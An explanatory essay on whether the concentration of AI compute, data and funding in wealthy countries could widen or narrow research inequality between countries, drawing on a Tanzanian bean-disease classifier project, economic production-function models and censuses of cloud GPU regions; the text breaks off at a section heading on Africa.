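# How Concentrated Compute, Data and Funding Could Widen Research Inequality Between Countries Through AI

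## What AI-based research needs and why access could be unequal

Research inequality between countries is the gap in how much research they produce and how much of it other people use. Countries in North America, northern and western Europe and Australia have long published far more per inhabitant than most of the world. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from examples to classify, predict or generate, has spread through nearly every field of science since about 2015. It needs computing power, data, money and skilled staff, which are mostly in a few wealthy countries and China. AI could therefore widen the gap, but it could also narrow it, because a cheap or free model can do work that a poor university cannot hire a specialist to do.

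### Method, assistant, invention

The phrase "AI in science" covers activities with very different needs. AI-based research uses AI methods to collect or analyse its data, so a study fails if the AI does. Examples include a hospital team training a program to find tumours in scans and a political scientist using a language model to sort ten thousand speeches by topic.

A historian who asks a chatbot to correct her English or find articles is using AI as an assistant. She needs an internet connection and perhaps a subscription, and her study itself may not involve AI. Developing AI means building new or better models, software or chips, and some of that work costs more than most universities could afford.

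In *When AI Meets Science*, a study of 227 million scholarly works, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) use much the same categories and add one for people who only write about AI. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, because an engineer who writes a new program to solve a farming problem is both using AI and developing it. The distinction between AI as an assistant and AI as a method is also becoming less clear, since a researcher who hands an entire analysis to an AI agent makes the assistant part of the method. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) separates assistants that work under close human direction from "agentic" systems, which plan and run a whole computational study, and from laboratories in which a machine chooses the next physical experiment. King expects such machines to make science faster and cheaper, but warns that they could concentrate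 scientific power.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first made for drawing images. GPUs are accelerators, which, as *AI Sovereignty* (2026) explains, let a server do many calculations in parallel. Researchers budget compute in GPU hours, each of which is one GPU running for an hour. Old chips do less in an hour than new ones, so GPU hours are only roughly comparable.

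Training builds a model from data by going through the examples repeatedly and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its answers fit. Inference runs the finished model on a new case. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, makes explicit that inference, unlike training, is a recurring cost because every use takes more computing.

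High-performance computing (HPC) is work on supercomputers or large shared clusters. Researchers without access to one can rent machines in a company's data centre by the hour, which is known as cloud rental. They can also avoid the cost of training by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) presents such models as one of the main ways for poorer countries to gain AI capacity, because someone else has paid for the training and the smaller versions run on ordinary servers. It describes this as a partial way around the hardware barrier.

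The study by Castro-Torres and colleagues illustrates why "partial" is the right word. They used a fairly small existing model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to list the methods mentioned in abstracts, and trained none of their own. Running it took about 92 hours on 96 GPUs of the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona, or some 8,800 GPU hours. All three researchers work at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. At €2 per GPU hour, the price in another project's accounts below, a team without such an employer would have needed almost €18,000 for inference alone.

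### One project from start to finish

Upendo Mwaibale and three co-workers at the Nelson Mandela African Institution of Science and Technology in Arusha, Tanzania, wanted a program that could tell from a phone photograph whether a bean plant was healthy or had rust or anthracnose. Both are fungal diseases, and rust can take the whole crop if nobody treats it. A team with this aim has to obtain:

- labelled images, that is, photographs that someone competent has marked with the correct diagnosis;
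- GPU hours to train the model, and some computing to run it afterwards;
- an engineer who can prepare the data, adapt a model and test it;
- a grant to pay for the fieldwork, the experts' time and everything else.

Mwaibale, Mduma and colleagues (2025) needed the most people to prepare their images. For *Enhancing detection of common bean diseases*, the team gathered 59,072 photographs over three months on farms in the Southern Highlands. Agricultural extension agents, who visit and advise farmers, labelled the photographs, and local researchers checked the labels.

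Downloading somebody else's pictures would have been cheaper but would probably have failed. The best-known public collection, PlantVillage, holds 54,306 images, nearly all taken in laboratories against plain backgrounds. In *AgriPath*, Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026) trained standard image classifiers only on laboratory pictures and scored them from 0 to 100, penalising both missed diseases and false alarms. The classifiers scored above 96 on other laboratory pictures but below 7 on pictures from real fields. Licences can also restrict reuse. Among the public crop-disease collections that *SAGE* (2026) lists, several declare no licence, and one forbids both commercial use and any altered version.

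A new crop or region often requires new fieldwork. For *A labelled dataset of healthy and diseased common bean*, Mduma and Laizer (2026) spent all of 2024 collecting 155,842 bean photographs in northern Tanzania. At least two experts judged each picture, and the farmers signed consent forms. For *Irish potato imagery dataset for detection of early and late blight diseases*, Laizer and Mduma (2025) collected 58,709 potato photographs over six months. All these pictures are free to download, which gives the next team in the region an advantage that Mwaibale's team did not have.

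Researchers can reduce the need for expert labour in two ways. One is to start from a model already trained on images. *A100* (2026) reports that its plant-image model, which shares its name with an Nvidia chip, identified diseases correctly 99% of the time after training on a full labelled set, 96% with a tenth of the labels and 86% with a hundredth. The other is to have AI models do the labelling. Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis*, work for Digital Green, whose advice service has received 1.16 million photographs, mostly from farmers in Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had five commercial and open models vote on what each picture in a sample showed. In more than half of their disease answers, the models declined to name the problem. Where the vote succeeded, the accuracy figures measure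 agreement with other models, and nobody knows how often a plant pathologist would agree. This method also replaces local experts with models from a few foreign companies.

Computing was a small part of the project. Mwaibale and colleagues started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of general photographs. Adapting it to bean leaves took about six hours on one GPU. *EngGPT2* (2026) puts the development of a language model at about 250,000 GPU hours, or €500,000 at €2 an hour. At the same rate, training the bean model would have cost €12.

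A project takes more computing than a single training run, though. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Pre-training for Agricultural Disease Classification* (2026) reports 76 hours of work on a single GPU, of which adapting the model to its task took only eight. The rest went to preliminary training, searching for good settings and training rival models for comparison. Even a small shortage of computing power can affect research decisions. Mwaibale and colleagues stopped training after six passes through the data, partly because of "computational restrictions". To make the model cope better with blurred and noisy pictures, they chose a quick technique over one that gave slightly better protection but took three times as long to train. They report 99.4% accuracy, but accuracy on an unfamiliar farm is probably lower. Their test set was a fifth of a collection they had enlarged with altered copies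 of the photographs, so versions of the same leaf may have appeared in both training and test data.

A team without a GPU can rent one or use a free service. *Development of a Cacao Disease Identification and Management App Using Deep Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on Amazon SageMaker, Google Colab and Kaggle, which avoided the need for a powerful workstation. Running a trained classifier is also cheap. Ganesh and colleagues estimate that serving about 47,000 diagnoses on ordinary processors would cost $100 a month, compared with $924 for a larger model that needs GPUs. They calculated these figures from Amazon's price list, before the new system had gone into service.

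The engineer's work is easy to overlook. Someone had to write the scripts that removed corrupt files and matched Mduma and Laizer's pictures to their records, try out learning rates, and write the code that adds noise to training images. A research group that can download data and get a cloud account still needs someone who can do this work.

AI-based research also needs funding. In January 2021 the Lacuna Fund, which pays for labelled datasets in low- and middle-income countries, awarded $239,791 for pictures and other measurements of crop diseases in Uganda, Tanzania, Namibia and Ghana, according to *Lacuna Fund in Agriculture* (2021), a page by the leader of the Tanzanian team. The plan named six crops, but the fund's later account, *Two New Available Agriculture & Language Datasets, 2023 Grantee Convening*, lists five, with the Arusha institution among the partners. The Gates Foundation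 had earlier made a larger grant of $493,396 over 49 months for work on the diagnosis and spread of cassava viruses in East Africa, according to its *Makerere University* (2014) page. Even well-funded projects can run short of labels. *iCassava 2019 Fine-Grained Visual Categorization Challenge* (2019) reports that the cassava photographs released for a competition by Makerere's AI laboratory and Uganda's crop research institute comprised 9,436 labelled pictures and 12,595 without labels.

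The 76 GPU hours, at €2 each, come to about €150, which is small compared with those grants. Cheaper chips would change little for a project like this one, but a lack of field staff, experts or funders would stop it. Compute may run out first for a project that has to run a model over hundreds of millions of documents or train a large model from scratch. Access to AI therefore depends on the project, and a country can be well placed for one kind and shut out of another.

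### The claim

Castro-Torres and colleagues write that AI adoption could, as a side effect, help to widen existing inequalities in knowledge production between countries and world regions, because the financial, technical and material resources for developing and adopting AI "are concentrated in wealthy nations". They cite Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* for this concentration. Their own data show where AI-based papers come from, but they do not test whether a shortage of resources is the reason.

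It would be hard to test whether concentrated compute, data and funding widen research inequality between countries through AI. One would have to show that researchers with less compute, data or money use AI less, or benefit less from it, because of that shortage rather than because of other factors, such as the fields in which a country specialises, heavy teaching loads or journal practices. Finding that poor countries publish few AI-based papers would not be enough, since they publish few papers of any sort. The claim also depends on the resources being hard to replace. If an open-weight model and a rented GPU do nearly as well as a private cluster, the concentration of clusters matters much less.

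Research was already very unequal before AI. Castro-Torres and colleagues note that the map of AI-based papers per inhabitant resembles earlier maps of research in general. The maps would look similar whether AI had left the old differences unchanged or made them somewhat larger or smaller, so the resemblance alone doesn't show whether AI has affected inequality.

### How to measure the gap

There are at least three reasonable ways to measure it:

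- AI-based papers per 100,000 inhabitants, the AI adoption rate, which shows how much of this research a country produces for its size;
- AI-based papers as a percentage of all the country's papers, the AI prevalence, which shows how far its researchers have turned to AI;
- the country's presence among the most cited AI-based papers, which shows whether others take up its work.

Adoption and prevalence are linked by simple arithmetic. A country's adoption rate is its total number of papers per 100,000 inhabitants multiplied by its AI prevalence. If two countries have the same prevalence, the gap between their adoption rates is exactly the old gap in total output. Where the poorer country has the higher prevalence, the gap in AI-based papers is smaller than the gap in papers overall. (AI may also change the total, for instance if assistants help people to write faster, and the prevalence figure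 does not capture that.)

Measures based on the most cited papers are different because places are limited. In the top hundred papers, for example, one country can gain a place only when another loses one, however much both have improved.

The measures can easily give opposite results. The table covers two imaginary countries with equal populations over ten years and counts only their papers.

| | Rich country, year 1 | Rich country, year 10 | Poor country, year 1 | Poor country, year 10 |
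|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers per 100,000 inhabitants | 300 | 300 | 10 | 10 |
| AI-based papers per 100,000 inhabitants | 6 | 15 | 0.2 | 1 |
| AI-based papers as a share of all papers | 2% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Places among the 100 most cited AI-based papers | 97 | 99 | 3 | 1 |

Whether the poor country is catching up depends on the measure. Its prevalence used to equal the rich country's and is now twice as high. Its adoption rate has risen from a thirtieth of the rich country's to a fifteenth, but the difference between them has grown from 5.8 to 14 papers per 100,000 inhabitants. The poor country has almost disappeared from the most cited papers.

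Real figures can show a similar pattern. Castro-Torres and colleagues describe a "swapped rank" between adoption and prevalence, in which rich countries generally lead on adoption and a belt of countries from Indonesia to Algeria leads on prevalence. A high prevalence may mean that a country's researchers have found a cheap way to do good science, or that a small research system has put much of its effort into one fashionable method.

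## What economic theory predicts

Economists have formulas that relate a research system's inputs to its discoveries. Most come from the theory of economic growth, so applying them to gaps between countries takes some care. They still show under what conditions concentrated resources would widen those gaps and AI would narrow them.

### The research production function

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson asked how much faster the US economy would grow if scientists in every field took up deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks. Research Professional News (2024) reported on the study when it appeared in the journal *Research Policy*. It starts from a standard formula, the research production function:

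new ideas = B × K^β × L^γ × A^θ

- K is research capital, meaning equipment and machines. In the deep-learning estimate it is the compute that went into training.
- L is the number of researchers, adjusted for their skill.
- A is the stock of ideas that researchers can already draw on.
- B is a constant that scales the result up or down.
- β, γ and θ are exponents, which give the strength of each input's effect. If β is 0.15, 1% more capital brings about 0.15% more new ideas.

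Because the inputs are multiplied together, more or better people can make up for part of a compute shortage, but a team with no compute produces nothing.

The three researchers collected 151 computer-vision models from papers published between 2012 and 2021 and used 136 of them in their main calculation. Of these, 96 sorted photographs into categories and 40 located objects within a picture. The researchers estimated the compute used to train each model, and measured its new ideas by its gain in accuracy over the models that other researchers were then using for comparison. To measure a team's skill, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal standing from the authors' records, and used the network's internal score.

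Across both tasks, 1% more compute was associated with 0.145% to 0.176% faster progress, and 1% more skill with progress that was 0.28% to 0.30% faster. For locating objects alone, the compute exponent was about 0.25, though that estimate rests on only 40 models.

These exponents imply a capital intensity, the share of research cost that goes to equipment and computing instead of people. In a competitive market, a team that spends its money well puts β/(β + γ) of its budget into capital, which came to between 29% and 44% across versions of the estimate. US universities spend about 4% of their direct research money on capital equipment and software. The figure is about 6% in science and engineering and reaches 15% in physics and materials science. Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that deep-learning research is roughly five times as capital-intensive as current US science and engineering research.

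The "five times" figure compares what an efficient team ought to spend with what universities actually spend, and it counts only some costs. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Jones starts from US and OECD figures in which about a third of research and development (R&D) spending goes on things other than staff, including buildings, materials and machines. Deep learning would look much less unusual against that baseline, though the comparison should then also count the buildings and materials that deep-learning teams use.

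The estimate may also be somewhat high for AI-based research in general. It covers only papers with enough detail to work out their compute, and heavy users probably report it more often. Both tasks also come with hundreds of thousands of labelled images or more, so the teams were never short of data. However, the compute figures leave out trial runs, which adds noise and tends to lower the exponent.

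### A worked example

If two countries differ only in that one has 100 times the research capital of the other, the richer country produces 100^β times as many new ideas, because researchers, existing ideas and B cancel out. The table gives the result for several values of β, as an illustration only.

| Exponent on capital | Basis | New ideas in the richer country, as a multiple of the poorer country's |
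|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Ordinary research in an equipment-heavy field | 1.26 |
| 0.145 to 0.176 | Both computer-vision tasks together | 1.95 to 2.25 |
| 0.20 | Accounts of US R&D organisations | 2.51 |
| 0.25 | Locating objects in pictures | 3.16 |
| 0.29 to 0.44 | Computer-vision estimates, adjusted from teams to countries | 3.8 to 7.6 |

A hundredfold difference is plausible, since a small group of countries holds most of the computing power on the Top500 list of supercomputers, according to *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025).

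An exponent of 0.05 on capital is fairly high for ordinary research. If γ is 0.3, as in the vision models, capital takes 14% of the budget, the same share as in chemistry at US universities. With that exponent, a hundredfold advantage in equipment produces only about a quarter more ideas, compared with more than three times as many when the exponent is 0.25. A general move to deep learning would therefore make differences in equipment matter much more than they used to.

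The figure of 0.20 is a newer estimate from Douglas and Verstyuk's *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025). They took it from the accounts of US R&D organisations, where staff pay makes up about 80% of value added, and compared it with historical growth. Computing power in the United States has doubled about every two years, a 32-fold rise in a decade, so the formula implies that research output should double over that time (32^0.20 = 2). AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years, although growth in the number of researchers should have made them grow somewhat faster. Scores on machine-learning tests have doubled every two and a half to three years, faster than the formula implies. Douglas and Verstyuk think one likely reason is that AI has taken a growing share of all computing.

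The last row adjusts the computer-vision exponents, which describe single teams, to apply to a country. β and γ add up to only about 0.5, so doubling a team's people and compute would less than double its ideas. A country can instead use the extra people and compute to set up a second team. If doubling both inputs doubles a country's output, the two exponents must add up to 1. Scaling them up in proportion gives capital an exponent of 0.29 to 0.44.

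None of these figures comes from comparing countries. Besiroglu and colleagues were writing about economic growth, and concluded that US productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its long-run average if other fields followed computer vision. Extending their results to gaps between countries is an inference, which assumes that countries differ in the way research teams do and that what holds for image classification also holds for epidemiology or linguistics.

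The formula also gives no reason to single out compute. If γ is 0.3, a country with the same compute as another but a hundredth of the researchers would produce about a quarter as many ideas. That is a bigger loss than a hundredfold shortage of compute causes at any of the team-level exponents.

### Fixed costs and thresholds

The production function has no minimum level of compute, so a country with a hundredth of the compute still produces a third or a half of the ideas. Many real projects do have a minimum. A group that can afford only a hundredth of the GPU hours used to train the language model EngGPT2 cannot train a comparable model, so it has to build a much weaker one or do something else. If every project in a field has such a minimum, countries below it produce nothing in that field.

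In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz explain why AI may become concentrated in a few firms. An AI program costs a lot to create and almost nothing to copy, so one firm can serve a very large market. Such firms also build up data that make their programs better than a newcomer's. Korinek and Stiglitz see a risk of similar concentration between countries, with a few "superstar countries" collecting the income from AI. Research could also become concentrated in a few laboratories. A laboratory that has already bought a cluster and hired engineers can run another project at little extra cost, while a newcomer must pay for both before starting its first. Cloud rental reduces this advantage because a newcomer can pay for only the computing time it needs.

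The threshold also moves over time, in a direction that depends on the work. Douglas and Verstyuk report that the price of computing has roughly halved every two years. The compute used for the leading models has grown faster, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite an estimate that it has doubled about every six months since deep learning took off, a 16-fold rise every two years. At these rates, the cost of training a model of a given size would halve in two years, while the cost of matching the leaders would rise eightfold.

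These rates describe the period up to about 2022 and may have changed since. If prices kept falling at the same pace for a decade, the €500,000 cost of EngGPT2 would shrink to about €16,000. Such a threshold delays poor countries, perhaps by many years, but permanently excludes them only from work that has to keep up with the newest models.

*The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) uses economist Paul Romer's growth model, in which each new design has a fixed cost, and predicts that AI will lower that cost. If so, the threshold for producing new designs would fall for everyone, which would most help those just below it. But thinking of ideas is often the cheap part of research, and a laboratory that gets a hundred good hypotheses for free still has to pay to test them.

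### When one input is missing

A country can't use a computing cluster without data to process and people to run it. Economists call inputs that need each other complements. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, replacement is relatively easy. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and at 0 they work only in fixed proportions, like nuts and bolts.

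Jones describes research as many tasks whose results combine into an average weighted towards the weakest. An earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, covering hundreds of fields, finds that in the typical field this average is close to the harmonic mean. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, computing and fieldwork, and a country scores 1 on both, so its output is 1. Under the harmonic mean, multiplying its computing score by 100 raises output to only 1.98, and no amount of computing can raise it above 2. Cutting its fieldwork score to a hundredth lowers output to about 0.02. The study looked at contributions from people, not machines, so applying its result to AI is a guess, though a reasonable one.

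Complementarity between compute and other research inputs limits what countries can gain from more compute, whether they have the most or the least. Those with the most soon run out of other inputs to combine with it. In those with the least, a donated cluster may add almost nothing to research output if the missing input is a field team.

Besiroglu and colleagues also argue that if data and compute are complements, extra compute brings less where data are scarce. They expect such shortages to be temporary in economically important research, because somebody will pay to collect the data. That reasoning applies less well to a crop disease that mostly affects smallholders with little money.

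The number of trained people matters too. In *AI in Science* (2026), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl split research into finding a question, having an idea, designing a test and carrying it out, and they multiply a team's productivity at the four stages to get its output. If AI makes a team 20% better at all four, its output roughly doubles (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). If AI helps with only one stage, output rises by 20%. In their model, the benefit of better AI also grows with the share of scientists who are expert in using it, so a country whose AI-trained scientists have left would gain less from the same free tool. They assume that some steps will still need human judgement for at least the next ten years or so. If AI agents take over more of that judgement, the number of experts will matter less.

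It is unclear how far researchers can make up for missing compute, and estimates differ widely. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimate this from how the mix of compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. The first version of their analysis gives an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, so researchers can replace compute quite easily. The second version measures compute by how many experiments it allows at close to the size of the company's newest models. It gives an elasticity of about zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

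Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Besiroglu and colleagues found a value of about 1 in their vision data, which is between the two. A team in a poor country that runs small experiments on finished models is probably closer to the first version. A team that wants to improve the newest models is closer to the second, where skill can do little to make up for a lack of compute.

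### Whether a lead feeds on itself

Research results bring grants, grants buy compute, and compute helps produce more results. The production function suggests that this cumulative advantage is too weak to make every lead grow without limit.

In the earlier example of two countries with a hundredfold difference in capital, the richer one produces 3.16 times as many ideas if β is 0.25. If funders then allocate the next round of compute in proportion to results, the compute ratio falls from 100 to 3.16, and the ratio of ideas falls to 1.33. The gap narrows because each extra GPU hour adds less than the one before. To keep the original gap, funders would have to give the richer country 100 times as much compute for about three times the results.

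For the gap to grow, something else has to reinforce the loop. A funder might give its only cluster to the top-ranked applicant, so that an applicant with a small lead gets all the compute. Researchers might move abroad to use better equipment. Knowledge might stay where it was produced, so that a country benefits more from its own past work than from work done elsewhere. Countries also buy much of their compute because they are rich, regardless of the quality of their papers, so the starting ratio may never shrink.

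There is evidence that know-how stays within countries to some extent. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), Zhou, Pan and Ke sorted 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and treated two topics as close if the same people tended to write about both. A country was more likely to start specialising in a topic if it already specialised in close ones. Papers near a country's existing strengths were also more likely to be among the most cited.

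"Specialised" in this study means that a topic takes up a larger share of a country's AI papers than of the world's, so a country with very few papers can be specialised in many topics. The study therefore shows that countries build on what they already do, but not that the leading countries are increasing their lead. It also covers research in AI conferences and journals, and a hospital or agricultural institute that uses AI may follow a different path.

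### The case for narrowing

One researcher's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. Besiroglu and colleagues assume that all researchers draw on the same stock of ideas, which they think is reasonable for machine learning because people post their papers and code openly. Under this assumption, the 3.16-fold lead in the worked example would stay the same over time. If each country could build only on its own ideas, the lead would grow over the years towards tenfold, with θ at 0.5, the value they use in their illustrations.

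Trained models are even easier to pass on. A team needs the skill to reproduce a published method, but it can download a trained model and adapt it, as the bean team in Arusha did. Besiroglu and colleagues mention this as a reason why knowledge from AI-based research might spread faster than other knowledge. Korinek and Stiglitz fear the opposite. Much earlier technology grew out of basic research that governments in rich countries paid for and anybody could use. If companies do more of this research and keep the results to themselves, poorer countries will find it harder to catch up.

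If the price of inference halves everywhere, both countries can buy twice as much computing, so the ratio between them stays at 100 and the relative gap in the production function does not change. Cheaper computing narrows the gap only where researchers need a certain amount and no more. For example, a political scientist who has sorted all the speeches she is studying by topic gains nothing from a second GPU. In research of that kind, the richer country's extra capacity goes unused, and each fall in price brings in more people who could not afford the work before.

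Better models can also expand what existing hardware can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology on AI research. Each unit of compute does more research, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. A laboratory with old hardware and few staff would benefit from both effects, and the second would help it more than it would help a laboratory that can hire freely.

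The strongest reason to expect AI to narrow the research gap between countries is that it may do the work of specialists whom poor countries lack. Jones discusses the "burden of knowledge", the idea that as knowledge accumulates, each researcher masters a smaller share of it. Projects then need more kinds of expert, and a small research system may not have them all.

Suppose a project needs five kinds of expert. A well-staffed university has a 90% chance of employing each kind, independently of the others, and a poorly staffed one has a 50% chance. The well-staffed university then has a 59% chance of having the full team and the poorly staffed one has a 3% chance, a ratio of about 19 to 1. If AI can stand in for two of the five experts, the chances become 73% and 13%, and the ratio drops to about 6 to 1. This assumes that the AI is as good as the missing experts and that someone can notice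 when it is wrong. Experiments with AI assistants can test whether researchers with the fewest advantages gain the most.

Jones's model gives a reason to doubt this. A research team uses AI for a task only when the AI does more per dollar than a person, so laboratories in places with low wages adopt it later and save less money. Suppose that an AI can do an hour of a research assistant's work for $5. A laboratory that pays its assistants $30 an hour saves $25 by using it, while one that pays $3 keeps using assistants. If the price of the AI falls to $1, both laboratories use it, but the first saves $29 an hour and the second saves $2.

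The objection applies to work that local people can do, but much less to work that nobody in the country can do, because low wages don't help when there is no one to hire. AI should therefore narrow the gap most where expertise is missing altogether, and least where it is available at low wages.

### What poor countries have in plenty

Some of the optimism about AI rests on a model of international trade that the Swedish economists Eli Heckscher and Bertil Ohlin developed in the early twentieth century. In the model, countries differ in their supplies of land, capital, and skilled and unskilled labour. Each country exports goods that rely heavily on the resources it has in abundance and imports goods that rely heavily on those it lacks. For example, a country with plenty of farmland and few engineers exports grain and imports machines.

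If AI acts as a large new supply of skilled labour, skilled work becomes cheaper everywhere and skilled workers' pay falls relative to that of other workers. Rich countries have more skilled workers, so average wages in rich and poor countries move closer together. But the income from the AI itself goes to whoever owns the models, chips and data centres, so total incomes can move apart even while wages converge.

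In the Heckscher-Ohlin model, countries gain by specialising. A country short of compute would do best to leave compute-heavy research to others and use the results, which costs little when the papers are public. Its farmers and patients might well be better off, but it would publish hardly any AI-based research. Specialisation can therefore improve welfare while widening the gap in knowledge production between countries.

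Poor countries have resources that compute-rich laboratories lack, including field sites, patient groups and languages that few outsiders have recorded. The crop-disease classifiers that failed on field photographs showed that local data can be hard to replace. But countries in the model gain by selling at a world price, and research data seldom have one. When a team in Tanzania puts its bean photographs online for free, a better-equipped group elsewhere can use them in a paper and need only cite the team. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that selling data would make up for what developing countries stand to lose. They think extra variety in data may be worth little, and future methods may need less data. The basic model also assumes that factors of production stay in their own country, but scientists emigrate and laboratories can rent GPUs on other continents.

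Korinek and Stiglitz model how AI could leave a country worse off. In their model, the world produces output from capital and labour, and a new technology shifts part of the work from labour to capital. Total output rises, but labour's share of it falls. A country that owns little capital can lose more from the smaller share than it gains from the larger total. They derive a threshold of capital per worker below which a country loses overall. If capital earns a third of income and the world has two units of it per worker, in the model's units, the threshold is about 44% of the world average.

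That result holds in the short run. Over time, the higher return on capital leads people to build more of it, which raises wages. If capital and labour are the only inputs and the long-run interest rate does not change, workers end up better off than before. If production also uses an input in fixed supply, such as land, they may stay worse off.

These predictions are about national income, which affects research indirectly. A government that loses export earnings has less to spend on universities, so a country could fall behind in research because AI harmed its manufacturing. Korinek and Stiglitz also see opportunities for developing countries, which they advise to choose existing technologies and adapt them. Their main example is farming, where software has to suit local crops, soils and weather, and they want government extension services to help spread it. Adapting a model this way takes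 little compute and a lot of local knowledge, so the production function implies that it is a good choice for a country with few GPUs.

### What each side should expect to see

A rise in the number of AI-based papers from poor countries would not show which side is right, because the number is rising in almost every country. Comparing fields would be more informative. If concentrated resources widen the gap, countries with little compute should fall behind mainly in fields where AI needs heavy computing, and keep their position in fields where a free model on an ordinary machine is enough. A country that suddenly gets more compute, with no change in its staff or data, should also start to catch up in the compute-heavy fields.

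If AI narrows the research gap between countries, those with the fewest specialists should gain the most in both papers and citations, and these gains should occur in the fields where AI can do the specialists' work. They should begin soon after a good model becomes free to download, and much later or not at all in fields without one.

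## Where the computing power is and what it costs researchers

Testing either prediction requires knowing which countries are short of compute, but nobody has a complete count. Cloud companies keep the number of chips at each site confidential, so researchers estimate it from public information. Some count facilities, while others calculate computing speed or electrical power. The United States has about 20% of the world's compute by one of these measures and about 75% by another.

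### Facilities

In October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins checked the websites and customer menus of six cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) for *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). Providers divide their service into regions, each a group of linked data centres near a particular city, and customers must choose a region to see which GPUs are available there. The researchers recorded which regions offered Nvidia's main AI chips, chiefly the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100 from 2023. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 30 of those countries had at least one region with GPUs.

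They then sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

- The Compute North has A100s or H100s, which are suitable for training models. It consists of the United States, China and 15 others, including Japan, France and India.
- The Compute South has nothing better than V100s, which the researchers consider more useful for running models than for training them. Its 13 members include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and, despite the name, Switzerland.
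- The Compute Desert has no GPUs from these providers. It takes in every other country, among them Norway, the United Arab Emirates and all of Africa except South Africa.

Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands. China had more GPU regions than the United States (27 to 22), but most of China's relied on V100s.

This census counts each region once, regardless of how many GPUs it holds. It also leaves out chips cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's. Experts interviewed for it generally thought that American regions hold more GPUs of any given type, so the real gap is probably wider than the map shows.

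The line between North and South matters less for research than the names suggest. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, now runs an automated version of the census. Its *AI compute* puts the V100 in a class of chips that can adapt existing models as well as run them. The bean team in Arusha adapted an existing model. A researcher in Brazil or South Africa could do the same in a local data centre, while one in Tanzania would need her own machine or a connection to one abroad.

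*AI Compute Sovereignty*, the 2025 update by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, added three European providers, bringing coverage to about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 cloud regions counted have AI chips. These regions are in 33 countries, of which 24 have chips fit for training and nine have only chips for running models. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives the total as 32 countries. Brazil is the only host country in South America, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. The 2023 census had also found V100 chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so either providers have withdrawn old chips there or the researchers have changed what they count.

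A country can host a data centre without controlling it. American companies run 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder. The European Union hosts 27 of the regions, so foreign companies must run most of them.

### Calculating speed and electrical power

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used company announcements and other public records to add up the theoretical speed of the chips in several hundred large AI systems. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total and China about 15%. The American systems were equivalent to 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the Chinese systems to 110,000 and the European Union's systems to 50,000.

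The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing. Pilz and colleagues consider the national shares broadly reliable because they could check them against other data, but they warn that adding one system can change the distribution substantially. China's share rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% in early 2022 and then fell, and they are unsure whether the rise was real.

In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) measured electrical power to estimate greenhouse gas emissions. They compiled a list of 9,946 data centres and identified those built for AI from direct public evidence or signs such as liquid cooling and unusually dense racks. In 2024 these sites had a capacity of 13.8 gigawatts (GW), of which 9.2 GW, or 67%, was in the United States. If companies carry out their announced plans, the American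 share will be 73% in 2030 and China's about 5%.

The 5% estimate of China's share looks too low next to the 15% that Pilz and colleagues found. The lower estimate depends on public evidence about each site, and American companies probably publish more about theirs. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts over 90% of projected capacity in North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific, but it covers only six American firms.

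| Count | Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Cloud regions with AI chips, nine providers | 2025 | 20% | 17% |
| Xie and colleagues | Electrical power of AI data centres | 2024 | 67% | Under 14% (of electricity used) |
| Pilz and colleagues | Calculating speed of large AI systems | March 2025 | 75% | 15% |

Facilities are spread more evenly than capacity because providers put small cloud regions near many markets to give customers quick responses, but concentrate their training chips in a few places. The United States may have a larger share of computing speed than of electrical power because it gets the newest chips first, and these do more calculations per watt. Differences between the samples could also explain a gap of that size.

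### Africa's "less than 1%"

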